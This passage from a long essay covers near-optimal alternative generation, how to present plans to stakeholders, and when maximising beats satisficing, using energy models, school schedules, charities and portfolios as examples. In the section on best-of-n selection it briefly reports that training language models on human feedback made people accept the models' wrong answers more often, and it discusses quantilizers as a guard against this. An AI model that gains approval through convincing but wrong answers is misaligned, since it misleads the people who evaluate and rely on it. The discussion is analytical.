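Near-duplicate alternatives are the easiest to spot. Willis and Petraglia generated 18 diets with random objectives and a slack of 10 per cent, then used a program to sort them into six groups by the amount spent on cereals, dairy products and five other kinds of food. Half the diets fell into one group, while three groups had only one diet each. They kept the most typical diet from each group, which is a good way to shorten the list without losing the unusual diets.

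Van de Laar suggests also removing any plan that invests more than another plan in something and no less in anything else. This seems sensible if investment is only a cost. If the extra capacity could serve an unstated value, such as maintaining the power supply in a crisis, it would be safer to show the plan to the judge.

Gaps are harder to detect, because a missing plan looks the same as an impossible one. DeCarolis and colleagues ran hop, skip and jump 16 times on a model of American electricity and cars. Solar panels appeared in only two of the plans, both with a slack of 10 per cent, and supplied at most 9 per cent of the electricity in 2050. When the researchers removed the penalty on solar and plug-in cars, solar reached 18 per cent with a slack of only 2 per cent, so its rarity in the earlier plans did not mean it was too expensive.

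Turan and colleagues measured such gaps across the capacities of six technologies in a model of the Swiss energy system. Their method, ORACLE, uses two approximations of the near-optimal set. The inner one contains all mixtures of the plans found so far, so everything in it is near-optimal. The outer one contains every near-optimal plan, but may also contain plans that aren't near-optimal. Each round finds the point in the outer set that is furthest from the inner set, and then the near-optimal plan closest to that point. Adding this plan enlarges the inner set, and if the point itself wasn't near-optimal, the method cuts it out of the outer set. The distance from the furthest point to the inner set is an upper limit on how far any undiscovered near-optimal plan can be from a mixture of known ones.

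ORACLE reduced this distance to 1 gigawatt in 30 rounds and to 0.1 gigawatts in 144. Random directions still had a gap of about 4.5 gigawatts after 200 rounds, and hop, skip and jump made hardly any progress. The gap somewhat understates how well random directions did, because mixtures of the plans they found filled nearly as much space as ORACLE's. The method had found most of the set but couldn't prove it. Mixtures of the plans from hop, skip and jump covered very little.

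ORACLE's search for the furthest point got slower every round. In *G-ORACLE*, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) proved that a furthest point can always be found at a corner of the outer set, so it is enough to check the corners. On a European electricity model with eight capacities of interest, the old search took more than eight hours in round 94, while the new one never took more than seven seconds in 247 rounds. The new search may still struggle with many more capacities, because the number of corners grows.

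The opposite problem is having too many plans. Lombardi and colleagues mention a study that produced more than 50,000, too many for any judge to read. Even with 16 plans, DeCarolis and colleagues thought a full set of charts would be overwhelming, so they put the main features of all the plans in one summary chart and looked closely at a few.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the kind of problem and on whether the judge needs extremes or typical plans.

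| Method | Where it works | What it returns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop, skip and jump | Linear and yes-or-no problems, including large ones | A few contrasting plans | Can repeat itself and miss regions |
| Greatest distance | Models that are quick to solve | Very different plans | Each round is slow |
| Random directions | Large linear problems, with many computers | Corners | No natural place to stop |
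| Minimum and maximum | Any problem with a few variables of interest | The range of each variable | Ranges don't combine |
| Rejection sampling | Very few variables | An even sample | Wastes nearly all draws as variables increase |
| Hit-and-run | Convex sets | Typical plans | Needs many steps |
| Random constraints | Rosters, product configurations | A roughly even sample | Similar plans survive together |
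| Generative flow networks | Things built piece by piece, such as molecules | Varied plans, with high scores more likely | Needs training and a sensible scale |
| Superiorization | Very large convex problems | One feasible plan with a fairly good score | No general guarantee |
| ORACLE and G-ORACLE | Convex problems with a few quantities of interest | A map of the near-optimal set | Many runs of the full model |

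The number of variables matters less than the number of totals the judge cares about, which is usually small. An energy model can have more than 100,000 variables, but Turan and colleagues mapped only six capacities. Once such a map exists, hit-and-run can sample from it with very little computation, because it doesn't have to run the full model at every step. For a small convex problem, I would take the extremes from a few rounds of hop, skip and jump and add some mixtures of them.

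How much effort to spend is a separate question. Lombardi and colleagues recommend five levels for energy studies, and most of them make sense for other decisions too:

1. *Acknowledge the limitation.* State that other near-optimal plans may exist and consider whether they would change the conclusions. This requires no computing.
2. *Test the main claims.* If the best plan seems to show that wind is indispensable, minimise wind within the slack and see how much remains. This takes one more run of the model for each claim.
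3. *Show the flexibility.* Generate a range of plans, and repeat with a tighter and a looser slack.
4. *Map the near-optimal set.* Do this for the few variables that matter most, if the problem is convex.
5. *Design plans with the people concerned.* Use their reactions to decide where to search next.

The second level probably gives most people the most benefit for their effort. With one extra calculation, the town could learn that it doesn't need any wind, even though its cheapest plan uses only wind. The fifth level can be started without completing the fourth, because a few contrasting plans are enough to start the conversation, and the judge's objections can then guide the search.

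## Judging the alternatives and choosing one

People often work out what they want while looking through a set of plans. In 1999 the engineer Richard Balling argued that engineers should allow for this. Engineers usually wrote down objectives and constraints, ran an optimiser and presented the result. But the stated objectives often weren't what the owners wanted, and the owners discovered this only when they saw some designs. Balling proposed "design by shopping", in which engineers first produce many good designs and people then form their preferences by browsing them.

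People recognise their values more easily than they recall them, and browsing designs may also help to form their preferences. If it does, the designs on display partly determine what people end up wanting, and whoever selects the designs has a good deal of influence.

### Whether alternatives improve decisions

Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, presented experimental evidence that people working with a computer decide better when they see a few different alternatives than similar ones. Planners tend to get similar alternatives when they change a model's numbers slightly and solve it again. The result supports showing varied alternatives, but it doesn't show that several plans are better than a single recommendation.

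An experiment on design, described by the lecturer in *Human-Computer Interaction*, comes closer to that question. Some participants made several designs and shared them all, some made several and shared only the best, and some made and shared just one. Those who shared several did far better than the other two groups, so the benefit seems to have come from sharing several designs rather than just making them.

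Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote an algorithm to set school start times in Boston. Its schedule would have let about three-quarters of high-school students start at a time better suited to their age, but K-12 Dive reports that the city never implemented it. According to *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), it failed because the people affected felt excluded.

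Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on the same problem in San Francisco. Lian says that policymakers understand the aims but can't solve the problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know the policy context. This time the team found thousands of reasonable schedules and, according to the Darden School of Business, built them into interactive tools for policymakers. In 2021 the district changed the hours of all 133 schools, and *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* puts the saving on transport at more than $5 million a year.

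Families were mildly positive about the new hours. Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a poster on the follow-up survey, reports average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is very satisfied. Group averages ranged from 2.90 among American Indian and Alaskan Native families to 3.68 among Pacific Islander families. California had also passed a law requiring later start times, so officials in San Francisco had a strong reason to agree on something. The tools probably helped, but the comparison with Boston can't show how much.

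### What residents of an Arctic town chose

Researchers have rarely shown near-optimal plans to the people who would live with them. In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) name the 1990 airline scheduling experiment as an early exception. They ran their own pilot in Longyearbyen, a town on Svalbard that has replaced its coal power with diesel and isn't connected to any other grid.

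They computed 56,050 possible energy systems and asked 126 residents, about 5 per cent of the population, each to design one. The residents used five sliders for wind, solar, heat storage, hydrogen and imported green fuels. The screen allowed only combinations that would work, and showed how each choice affected seven measures, including cost, emissions and vulnerability to disruption.

Residents could spend up to 125 per cent more than the minimum. The median design cost 91 per cent more, but when the researchers asked afterwards how much extra would be acceptable, the median answer was 15 per cent.

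Vågerö and colleagues suggest that some residents didn't expect to pay, because Norway heavily subsidises the town. The sliders may also have raised spending, because with five of them the range of available designs grows very fast with cost. If the volume of designs within a slack *s* is proportional to *s*⁵, as it can be near the corner of a linear problem, half the designs cost at least 109 per cent more than the minimum. Someone who moved the sliders at random would then have spent more than the residents did. Residents who said they cared about a measure generally did better on it than those who didn't, so they weren't moving the sliders at random. But 91 per cent is weak evidence of what they would pay.

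Energy researchers usually assume a slack of between 2 and 20 per cent, and Lombardi and colleagues say the pilot supports this range. The range fits the extra amount residents said they would pay, but not the amount implied by their choices, and nobody had to pay either. Lombardi and colleagues also call for more and larger field trials.

Some residents asked for things that weren't on the screen, such as coal, nuclear power or lower consumption. The researchers had left out coal because of Norway's climate targets, and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too big for the town. Lower consumption was a reasonable request, but the model had no slider for it.

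### How many plans to show, and in what form

Comparing a small number of plans gives most of the benefit. If plan quality follows a bell curve and the judge can always spot the best plan, the best of five random plans is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of twenty is 1.87 better. Reading four times as many plans therefore adds only about 0.7 standard deviations.

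Long lists can put people off choosing, though this *choice overload* depends on the circumstances. In an experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a supermarket with either 24 jams or 6. Of the shoppers who stopped, 3 per cent bought jam after seeing the large display and 30 per cent after seeing the small one. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, they found an average effect close to zero. In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is hard and people are unsure what they want, as is often the case for a judge looking for unstated values.

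One remedy is to group similar plans and show one from each group, as Willis and Petraglia did with their diets. Sinha (2024) does this for American energy plans in *Diverse Solutions in Energy System Optimization*, but warns that the groups will be biased if the original search was poor.

Another remedy is to rank the plans by what people say they care about. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven people with a stake in the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany. They used the objectives these people named to guide the search for plans, then ranked the 691 results by the interviewees' stated preferences. Stakeholders in an earlier study, cited in the paper, had found a large set of plans hard to interpret. The ranking makes it easier to see where people agree. But choosing the top plan means maximising the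 stated values, with all the problems this brings, so it is safer to use the ranking to discard plans that nobody likes.

The order in which people see information also matters. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* describes a test of three flight-planning tools with 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots, in which early suggestions from the computer influenced how people assessed the situation and the other options. It therefore makes sense to show plans in random order, without marking the cheapest, and to ask for a first reaction before revealing any scores. In Longyearbyen everyone started from the same arbitrary design, and Vågerö and colleagues suggest giving each person a different random one in future.

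### Values that are easy to compare

People judging options tend to rely on whatever they can compare directly. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy asked people to predict which of two students would get better grades. Both students had taken the same test, and each had also taken a test the other had not. People gave the shared test more weight, and most did so without intending to or noticing.

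Describing every plan under the same headings helps with this, as long as the headings include things that have no number. Otherwise it can make matters worse, because a column of figures looks more complete than it is. In the Longyearbyen pilot, "visual impact" was the capacity of the wind turbines, so a field of solar panels scored zero. "Vulnerability" was a weighted sum in which dependence on imports counted for half, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. Nearly half the residents said vulnerability was one of their priorities, and some might have chosen quite different weights.

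It also helps to judge each plan alone before comparing them. In a 1996 study, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Those who saw only one offered about $24 for an intact copy with 10,000 entries, and $20 for a copy with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Those who saw both offered $19 for the intact copy and $27 for the torn one. Without a comparison, people can't easily tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see a torn cover. Neither method is always right, but if a judge's preference reverses, the reason may be a value worth writing down.

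### From an objection to a constraint

When a judge rejects a plan, someone has to work out what to change in the model. The town in the previous section had a budget of $1,100 for 100 units of electricity, with wind at $10 a unit, hydro at $12 and solar in between. Suppose a resident objects to the all-wind plan because it would supply no power on calm days.

A minimum amount from hydro and biomass is a better constraint than the more obvious limit on wind. If wind were limited to, say, 60 units, the cheapest plan would be 60 units of wind and 40 of solar, which leaves the town dark on calm nights. If the resident asks for at least 60 units from hydro and biomass, the cheapest plan costs $1,120, so no plan fits the $1,100 budget. The resident then has to accept 50 units, the most that budget allows, or persuade the town to spend more.

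For other decisions, the same process might go like this:

1. Ask what would have to change for the plan to be acceptable.
2. Write this as a constraint, and find a plan that meets it but might still have the fault. If the judge rejects that plan too, rewrite the constraint.
3. Check that the constraint doesn't exclude any plan the judge liked.
4. If no plan is left, ask which constraints could give way.
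5. Draw new plans from whatever remains.

The fourth step is often necessary. *Optimization Meets Participation* describes how Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer helped design school zones in San Francisco with people who updated their preferences as they saw new maps. Often no feasible map met every ideal constraint, so the paper's interactive tools help people find constraints they can relax, even when they disagree.

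People who can't explain why they prefer a plan can still guide the next search for plans. In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024) compare each favourite plan with the average of all the plans. If the favourite has at least 15 per cent more or less of some technology than average, the next search pushes that technology in the same direction. They tested this on 260 plans for Portugal's energy system, with five invented preferences standing in for real people. About 1 per cent of those plans came close to the best compromise between the five preferences, compared with about 18 per cent of the 270 plans in the new set.

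The method failed for one of the preferences, building little new infrastructure, because pushing technologies to their limits usually means building a lot of them.

Several rounds of conversation seem to work much better than one. Drossman and colleagues had language models play parents, principals and school officials, each with hidden preferences about the start times of ten schools. Another language model had to find a good schedule among 59,049 possibilities by talking to them and running an optimiser. It found the best schedule for its conversation partner 65 per cent of the time after a full conversation, but only 17 per cent after a single exchange, even when the partner tried to mention everything relevant at the start. Unlike the simulated people, whose preferences were fixed, real people may change theirs along the way, which makes the best schedule harder to define.

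### Harms that the description doesn't show

A judge can't object to a harm that isn't in the description. The most direct remedy is to show the plan to the people it would affect, as San Francisco did, because they may know things the planners don't. A small trial can also help.

When neither is possible, the psychologist Gary Klein recommends a *premortem*, in which people imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found in 2010 that premortems lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other techniques did, including listing its pros and cons. A premortem is a useful check on enthusiasm, but people can lose confidence in a plan without finding its real fault.

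### When choosing turns into maximising

A judge who looks through enough plans also becomes a maximiser, of their own approval. Suppose one plan in a hundred does serious hidden harm, and looks better than every harmless plan because of it. A factory, for example, might look cheap because it dumps its waste where the judge never sees it. If the judge always picks the most attractive plan, as in best-of-*n* selection, the chance of picking a harmful one is 5 per cent with five plans, 18 per cent with twenty and over 99 per cent with five hundred.

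Human approval seems to have this weakness. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training language models with human feedback made people more likely to accept the models' wrong answers, without making the models better at the tasks.

The simplest remedy is to keep the number of plans small. If the judge has to see many, it is safer to ask only whether each one is acceptable and draw at random from those that pass. This limits the risk, as a quantilizer does. If half of all plans pass, the chance of ending up with a harmful one is at most 2 per cent, however many the judge sees. The chosen plan will be somewhat worse on average, because the average plan in the better half is only 0.8 standard deviations above a typical one, compared with 1.16 for the best of five. With five plans, most people would reasonably just pick their favourite.

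The judge will probably also overrate the favourite, for the same reason that the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint. Someone who didn't take part in choosing should assess the plan afresh before the decision becomes final.

### When to stop looking

If plans arrive in random order, the chance that the next one will be better than all *n* before it is 1/(*n* + 1), which is one in ten after nine plans and one in twenty after nineteen. A judge who already has an acceptable plan can weigh that chance, and the likely size of the improvement, against the effort of reading another.

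Looking for missing constraints takes longer. If a fault occurs in one plan in ten, a judge who reads ten random plans has a 35 per cent chance of never seeing it. After thirty plans the chance is 4 per cent. A sensible judge therefore continues while each round produces new objections, and stops once a round produces none and at least one plan is acceptable. The judge can stop sooner if the decision is easy to reverse.

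Searching longer can bring better results but leave people less happy. In 2002 Barry Schwartz and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures how much people try to get the best of everything, with statements such as "I never settle for second best". They called high scorers *maximisers* and low scorers *satisficers*, after Herbert Simon's term. Maximisers tended to be less happy and feel more regret.

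Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz then followed 548 students from 11 universities as they looked for jobs in their final year. Their 2006 paper, *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, reports that maximisers found jobs with starting salaries about 20 per cent higher (roughly $44,500 against $37,100). But they were less satisfied with those jobs, and felt worse throughout the search. The researchers linked this to maximisers relying more on outside sources of information and fixating on options, including ones they didn't have.

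The students weren't randomly assigned to be maximisers, so the study can't show that maximising caused either result. Ambitious students might both score highly on the questionnaire and apply for better-paid work. Naturally anxious people might search more and enjoy any job less.

Later researchers also found that the questionnaire measures several things at once. In 2008, Gergana Nenkov and colleagues separated these into high standards, searching for alternatives and difficulty in deciding. That year, Dalia Diab and colleagues used a new questionnaire that focused on wanting the best, and found that people with high scores were no less happy than others. In 2016, Nathan Cheek and Schwartz proposed defining maximising as aiming to choose the best and searching widely for it, and treating difficulty in deciding as separate.

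Some experimental evidence suggests that a maximising frame of mind makes people regret their later choices more and feel less satisfied with them. Jingjing Ma and Neal Roese induced this frame of mind with short tasks in 2014. The choices were mostly small consumer decisions, so the effect on something like a career is uncertain. If the unhappiness comes mainly from endless searching rather than high standards, whoever is judging the plans can keep the standards and decide in advance how many plans to look at.

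## Recognising decisions in which maximising does better

Sampling, slack and showing a judge several plans all lose some of the stated value, and they can lose most of it when one option is far better than the rest.

Suppose nine options are worth 1 each on your stated values and a tenth is worth 100. Picking at random does better on average than maximising only if the tenth option's unstated losses exceed the average for the other nine by more than 99. If the tenth option were worth only 1.5, a difference of just over 0.5 would be enough.

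Slack makes no difference in this example, because the best option is the only one within 10 per cent of the maximum, or even within 90 per cent.

### How widely charities differ

Donors may face choices like this, though people disagree about how extreme those choices are. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) compares two ways of spending $40,000 on blindness. The money could train one guide dog and its owner in the United States, or it could cure more than 2,000 people in Africa through surgery for trachoma, an eye infection, at less than $20 per person cured.

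Few budgets allow that choice, so Ord also compares 108 health interventions in developing countries, using estimates published in 2006. The unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), roughly a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For $1,000, the worst intervention prevents 0.02 DALYs, the median one 5 and the best 300, which makes the best 15,000 times as good as the worst. If the best were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as good.

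Ord thinks differences this large outweigh most other concerns. It may be unfair to treat a million people in a rich city when the same treatment could be shared with the poorer countryside, but he doubts the unfairness cancels out 99 per cent of the benefit.

For someone deciding whether to maximise, though, the right comparison is with the mean rather than the worst option, because a random pick gives the mean on average and seldom lands on the worst. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) compares the best options with the mean. In large datasets on health, education, social policy and climate change, the top 2.5 per cent of options were about 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean.

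Even these figures probably overstate the difference, partly because of the optimizer's curse. In the 2006 estimates, $1,000 spent on bed nets against malaria saved 90 DALYs. By 2022, GiveWell's figures implied about 6. Some of the best opportunities are also gone, since large funders already pay for most childhood vaccination. After allowing for such problems, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top measurable options are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. A donor who rules out the worse half by common sense and then picks at random already gets about twice the mean.

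The newest data support the same conclusion. Happier Lives Institute's *Living review of WELLBY cost-effectiveness analyses* covers 24 charities. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The cost per WELLBY ranges from $9.49 for a campaign against lead in cosmetics in Ghana to $8,691 for a British charity that combines football with mentoring, a ratio of 916. The gain from maximising is smaller, a factor of about six, because a random pick from the 24 would produce about 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 on average, while the best charity produces 105.

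The Ghanaian campaign's lead is uncertain because its estimate relies on two studies with 947 people in total, neither of which could establish cause and effect. If the estimate is ten times too high, the campaign is worse than a random pick. Splitting the money equally among the top five would give about 59 WELLBYs per $1,000 on the stated figures. With that same error, the split would still give about 40, three times the average for a random pick.

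Some of the spread may also come from differences between the evaluators. The seven best results all came from the institute, which used different methods from the other three evaluators but also deliberately looks for the best charities. Among charities assessed by the same evaluator, the best is still 9 to 56 times as cost-effective as the worst.

The 24 charities aren't typical either. Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025), in *Giving to others*, know of no evaluation of a representative sample of charities. They suggest that $1,000 given to the best charities may do as much good as $200,000 given to a randomly selected one. The gap among the 24 is much smaller, since about $6,000 spread evenly over them would do as much good as $1,000 given to the best. But the sample leaves out most ordinary giving, which may be much less effective. For example, Plant and colleagues roughly estimate that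 guide dogs cost about $40,800 per WELLBY.

Harms can vary as widely as benefits. In one of the databases that 80,000 Hours examined, 19 per cent of about 370 American social programmes made people worse off overall, a few of them drastically. So a large lead on the stated value is a good reason to maximise only if the leading option is unlikely to do hidden harm on the same scale. Checking that option for serious harm is usually a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its lead.

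### When random draws find nothing

As shown earlier, sampling fails if acceptable plans are very rare. Suppose a nurse has to visit twelve patients in one day, each at a different fixed hour. Only one of the 479,001,600 possible orders works. A program that drew a million orders at random would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it, but anyone with a list of the times could write it down in a minute.

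When feasible plans are rare, it makes sense to search using the constraints instead of drawing plans at random. Rarity doesn't always justify optimising cost or profit as well, since a search for any feasible plan would also give the nurse the right order. Maximising becomes useful when no plan meets every requirement, as with the overfull truck.

### When the score covers nearly everything

A courier with a hundred parcels mostly wants a short route. If the addresses are scattered at random over a square town, a route that visits them in random order is between six and seven times as long as the shortest one. Few drivers have unstated preferences strong enough to justify the extra distance. Similarly, a packing plan that uses fewer pallets for the same goods is usually better.

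To test whether an objective is nearly complete, we can show the judge pairs of plans with equal scores. If the judge has no preference, the score probably leaves out nothing important that the judge can see. If the judge often has a clear preference, the score is missing something. For example, a driver might prefer one of two equally long routes because the other passes a school at closing time. Avoiding the school at that time is then a constraint worth adding.

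### When the unstated values improve too

Maximising an incomplete objective does no harm as long as the values it omits rise with it. Health programmes often raise incomes too, because healthy people can earn more. A donor who compares these programmes on health alone loses little if the ones that do most for health also do most for income.

The danger is that this can stop being true near the maximum. In a 2023 interview, *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, Ord explains why with the example of an athlete. At first, training improves both race times and the rest of the athlete's life. People take the easy improvements first, so the last steps are the ones they were most reluctant to take.

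Suppose a swimmer can take five steps to cut a race time. Better technique saves 5 seconds, a better diet saves 3 and a better trainer saves 2. Giving up all other hobbies saves 1 more second, and taking steroids saves another 0.2. Stopping after the first three steps gives 89 per cent of the possible gain and avoids nearly all the damage. Ord therefore recommends "doing most of the good that we can" instead of the most.

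This is compatible with his earlier essay. Moving money from the median health intervention to the best multiplies the stated benefit by 60, whereas the swimmer's last step adds less than 2 per cent to the total gain. Choosing the best of several existing options is usually safer than pushing one option to its limit.

A judge can look for the turning point by comparing plans near the top without seeing their scores. If the highest-scoring plan looks at least as good as one that scores 5 per cent lower, maximising is probably still safe. A correlation between score and judged quality across the full range of plans is much weaker evidence.

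### How good the estimates have to be

Even a complete objective helps little if the estimates are poor. Investment is the best-studied example. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing a mix of investments by weighing its expected return against its variance, which measures how much the return fluctuates. The simplest alternative, called 1/*N*, is to put the same amount into each of *N* investments.

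DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), compared the equal split with 14 optimising models on seven datasets, judging the portfolios by returns that had not been used to fit the models. They measured return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would find equally attractive, and the amount of trading. No model consistently beat the equal split. They calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data on American shares to outperform the equal split with 25 investments, and about 6,000 months with 50.

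Part of the reason is that the method needs many estimates. It uses an average return and a variance for each investment, and a covariance for each pair, which makes 350 estimates for 25 investments and 1,325 for 50. Average returns are especially hard to estimate. If a share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of 6.3 points.

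Suppose one share has a true average return 2 percentage points a year higher than another's, and the two fluctuate independently. An investor who picks the share with the higher ten-year average will choose correctly about 59 per cent of the time. With 250 years of data, this rises to 87 per cent.

In 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington defended optimisation, blaming its poor results on the short recent periods researchers had used to estimate average returns. With longer records, or even simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat the equal split. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a popular account in which investors must wait until the year 2500 for optimisation to pay off, and finds the academic research less clear-cut.

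Later results are mixed. Li found in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* that Markowitz's rules did significantly better than the equal split in no more than 10 per cent of datasets, and that most of the rules did worse overall. Investors can avoid estimating average returns by concentrating on reducing fluctuations. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) tests this approach with more sophisticated forecasts of volatility, and most of its models beat the equal split. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) discusses another remedy, choosing among fewer investments. In theory, having more investments to choose from can't hurt, but each extra one adds numbers to estimate.

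This evidence concerns estimation error rather than omitted values, because the investors in these studies care only about return and risk, and the objective includes both. The equal split also differs from a random pick, since holding many investments reduces risk more than holding one at random. So the evidence supports the earlier point that errors must be small compared with the differences between the options, but it doesn't show that sampling protects unstated values.

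Anyone with good records can run the same test on other decisions by letting the optimiser choose using only what people knew five years ago, then comparing the result with an equal split or a random pick. Where there are no such records, Coverage Critic suggests using several different models, because an option that looks good in all of them is more likely to be good than an option that looks good in only one.

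### Whether to distrust maximising in general

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that maximising is dangerous by default because it means putting everything else aside for one thing. He thinks this is a terrible idea unless we are really sure we have chosen the right thing. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to do as much good as possible, but they can't reliably define or measure that good and often disagree about it.

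For example, suppose 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians decided that doing the most good requires honesty, and 20 per cent decided that it permits useful lies. Karnofsky expects the movement would become unusually dishonest, which might make honesty less worthwhile for everyone else. He thought most members avoided such behaviour because they were reasonable people with a mixture of values, not because maximising was a good guide. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by a prominent effective altruist, he wrote that he would now make this part less reassuring.

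One could object that a competent maximiser would foresee and avoid these harms. Karnofsky answers that a sound goal can still be harmful to promote, because many people who adopt it will pursue it badly.

Moderation can also do harm. *Saving drowning children in light of perilous maximisation* (2023), a satirical reply, imagines someone who sees five children drowning in a shallow pond and saves only three or four, to avoid maximising. The joke works because leaving a child in the pond protects nothing else of value. Karnofsky's argument applies only where the last gains might require sacrificing something else, but people who adopt moderation as a slogan could easily forget this.

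In a comment on *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Ardenlk argues that people already face strong pressure to be moderate, because they want others to like them and want to live normal lives, and that uncertainty about what is good already makes effective altruists hedge their bets. Another commenter, Michel Justen, points out that most people who achieved great things pushed much harder than their peers. But so did many people who failed or did harm, and a person can push hard for something while refusing to sacrifice everything else for it.

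A maximiser can also have side constraints, such as never lying or breaking a promise. This suits values that people have known about for centuries, since the rules are short and violations are often easy to recognise. John Halstead objects in the comments that strict constraints would forbid almost everything, including driving a car, which adds to air pollution that foreseeably kills people. A ban on any risk of harm thus leaves the feasible set empty. The usual solution is to allow risks below a small threshold, which someone then has to choose.

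Other commenters suggest changing the objective. One, who works in operations research, recommends robust optimisation, which maximises the worst result over a range of plausible assumptions. Another, RoboTeddy, proposes multiplying the square roots of many different values, so that a plan scores badly if any of them is close to zero. With two values, a plan with 10 of one and 0.1 of the other scores 1, while a plan with 3 of each scores 3. Both methods make a maximiser more careful with listed values and doubts but don't protect unlisted values, so the choice between constraint satisfaction and optimisation still depends on how much is likely to be missing.

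### Signs to look for

Several of the conditions below can hold at once. Serious hidden harm matters most, because it can outweigh a large lead on the stated value. The last two conditions are therefore worth checking before relying on any that favour maximising.

| Condition | Observable sign | Procedure it favours |
|---|---|---|
| One option is far ahead | It still leads after we divide its score by ten | Maximise, after checking that option for serious harm |
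| Feasible plans are rare | A thousand random draws produce none | Search using the constraints; if no plan meets them all, minimise the violations |
| The objective is nearly complete | The judge doesn't mind which of two equal-scoring plans wins | Maximise |
| Unstated values rise with the score | The judge, not knowing the scores, likes the top plans at least as much as those just below | Maximise until this stops being true |
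| The missing values are familiar and easy to state | Each fits in a sentence, and anyone can check it | Add constraints, then maximise |
| The estimates are poor | On past data, the optimiser doesn't beat an equal split | Split equally, or shrink the estimates and compare fewer options |
| The optimum is flat | Plans within a few per cent of the best look very different | Generate varied alternatives and let the judge choose |
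| Unstated values compete with the score | The judge likes plans less as their scores rise, or each repair brings a new objection | Allow slack, or sample from ordinary plans |
| Serious faults are hard to see | Similar plans have caused harm years later, or to people nobody consulted | Stay close to plans with a long record, and try changes on a small scale |
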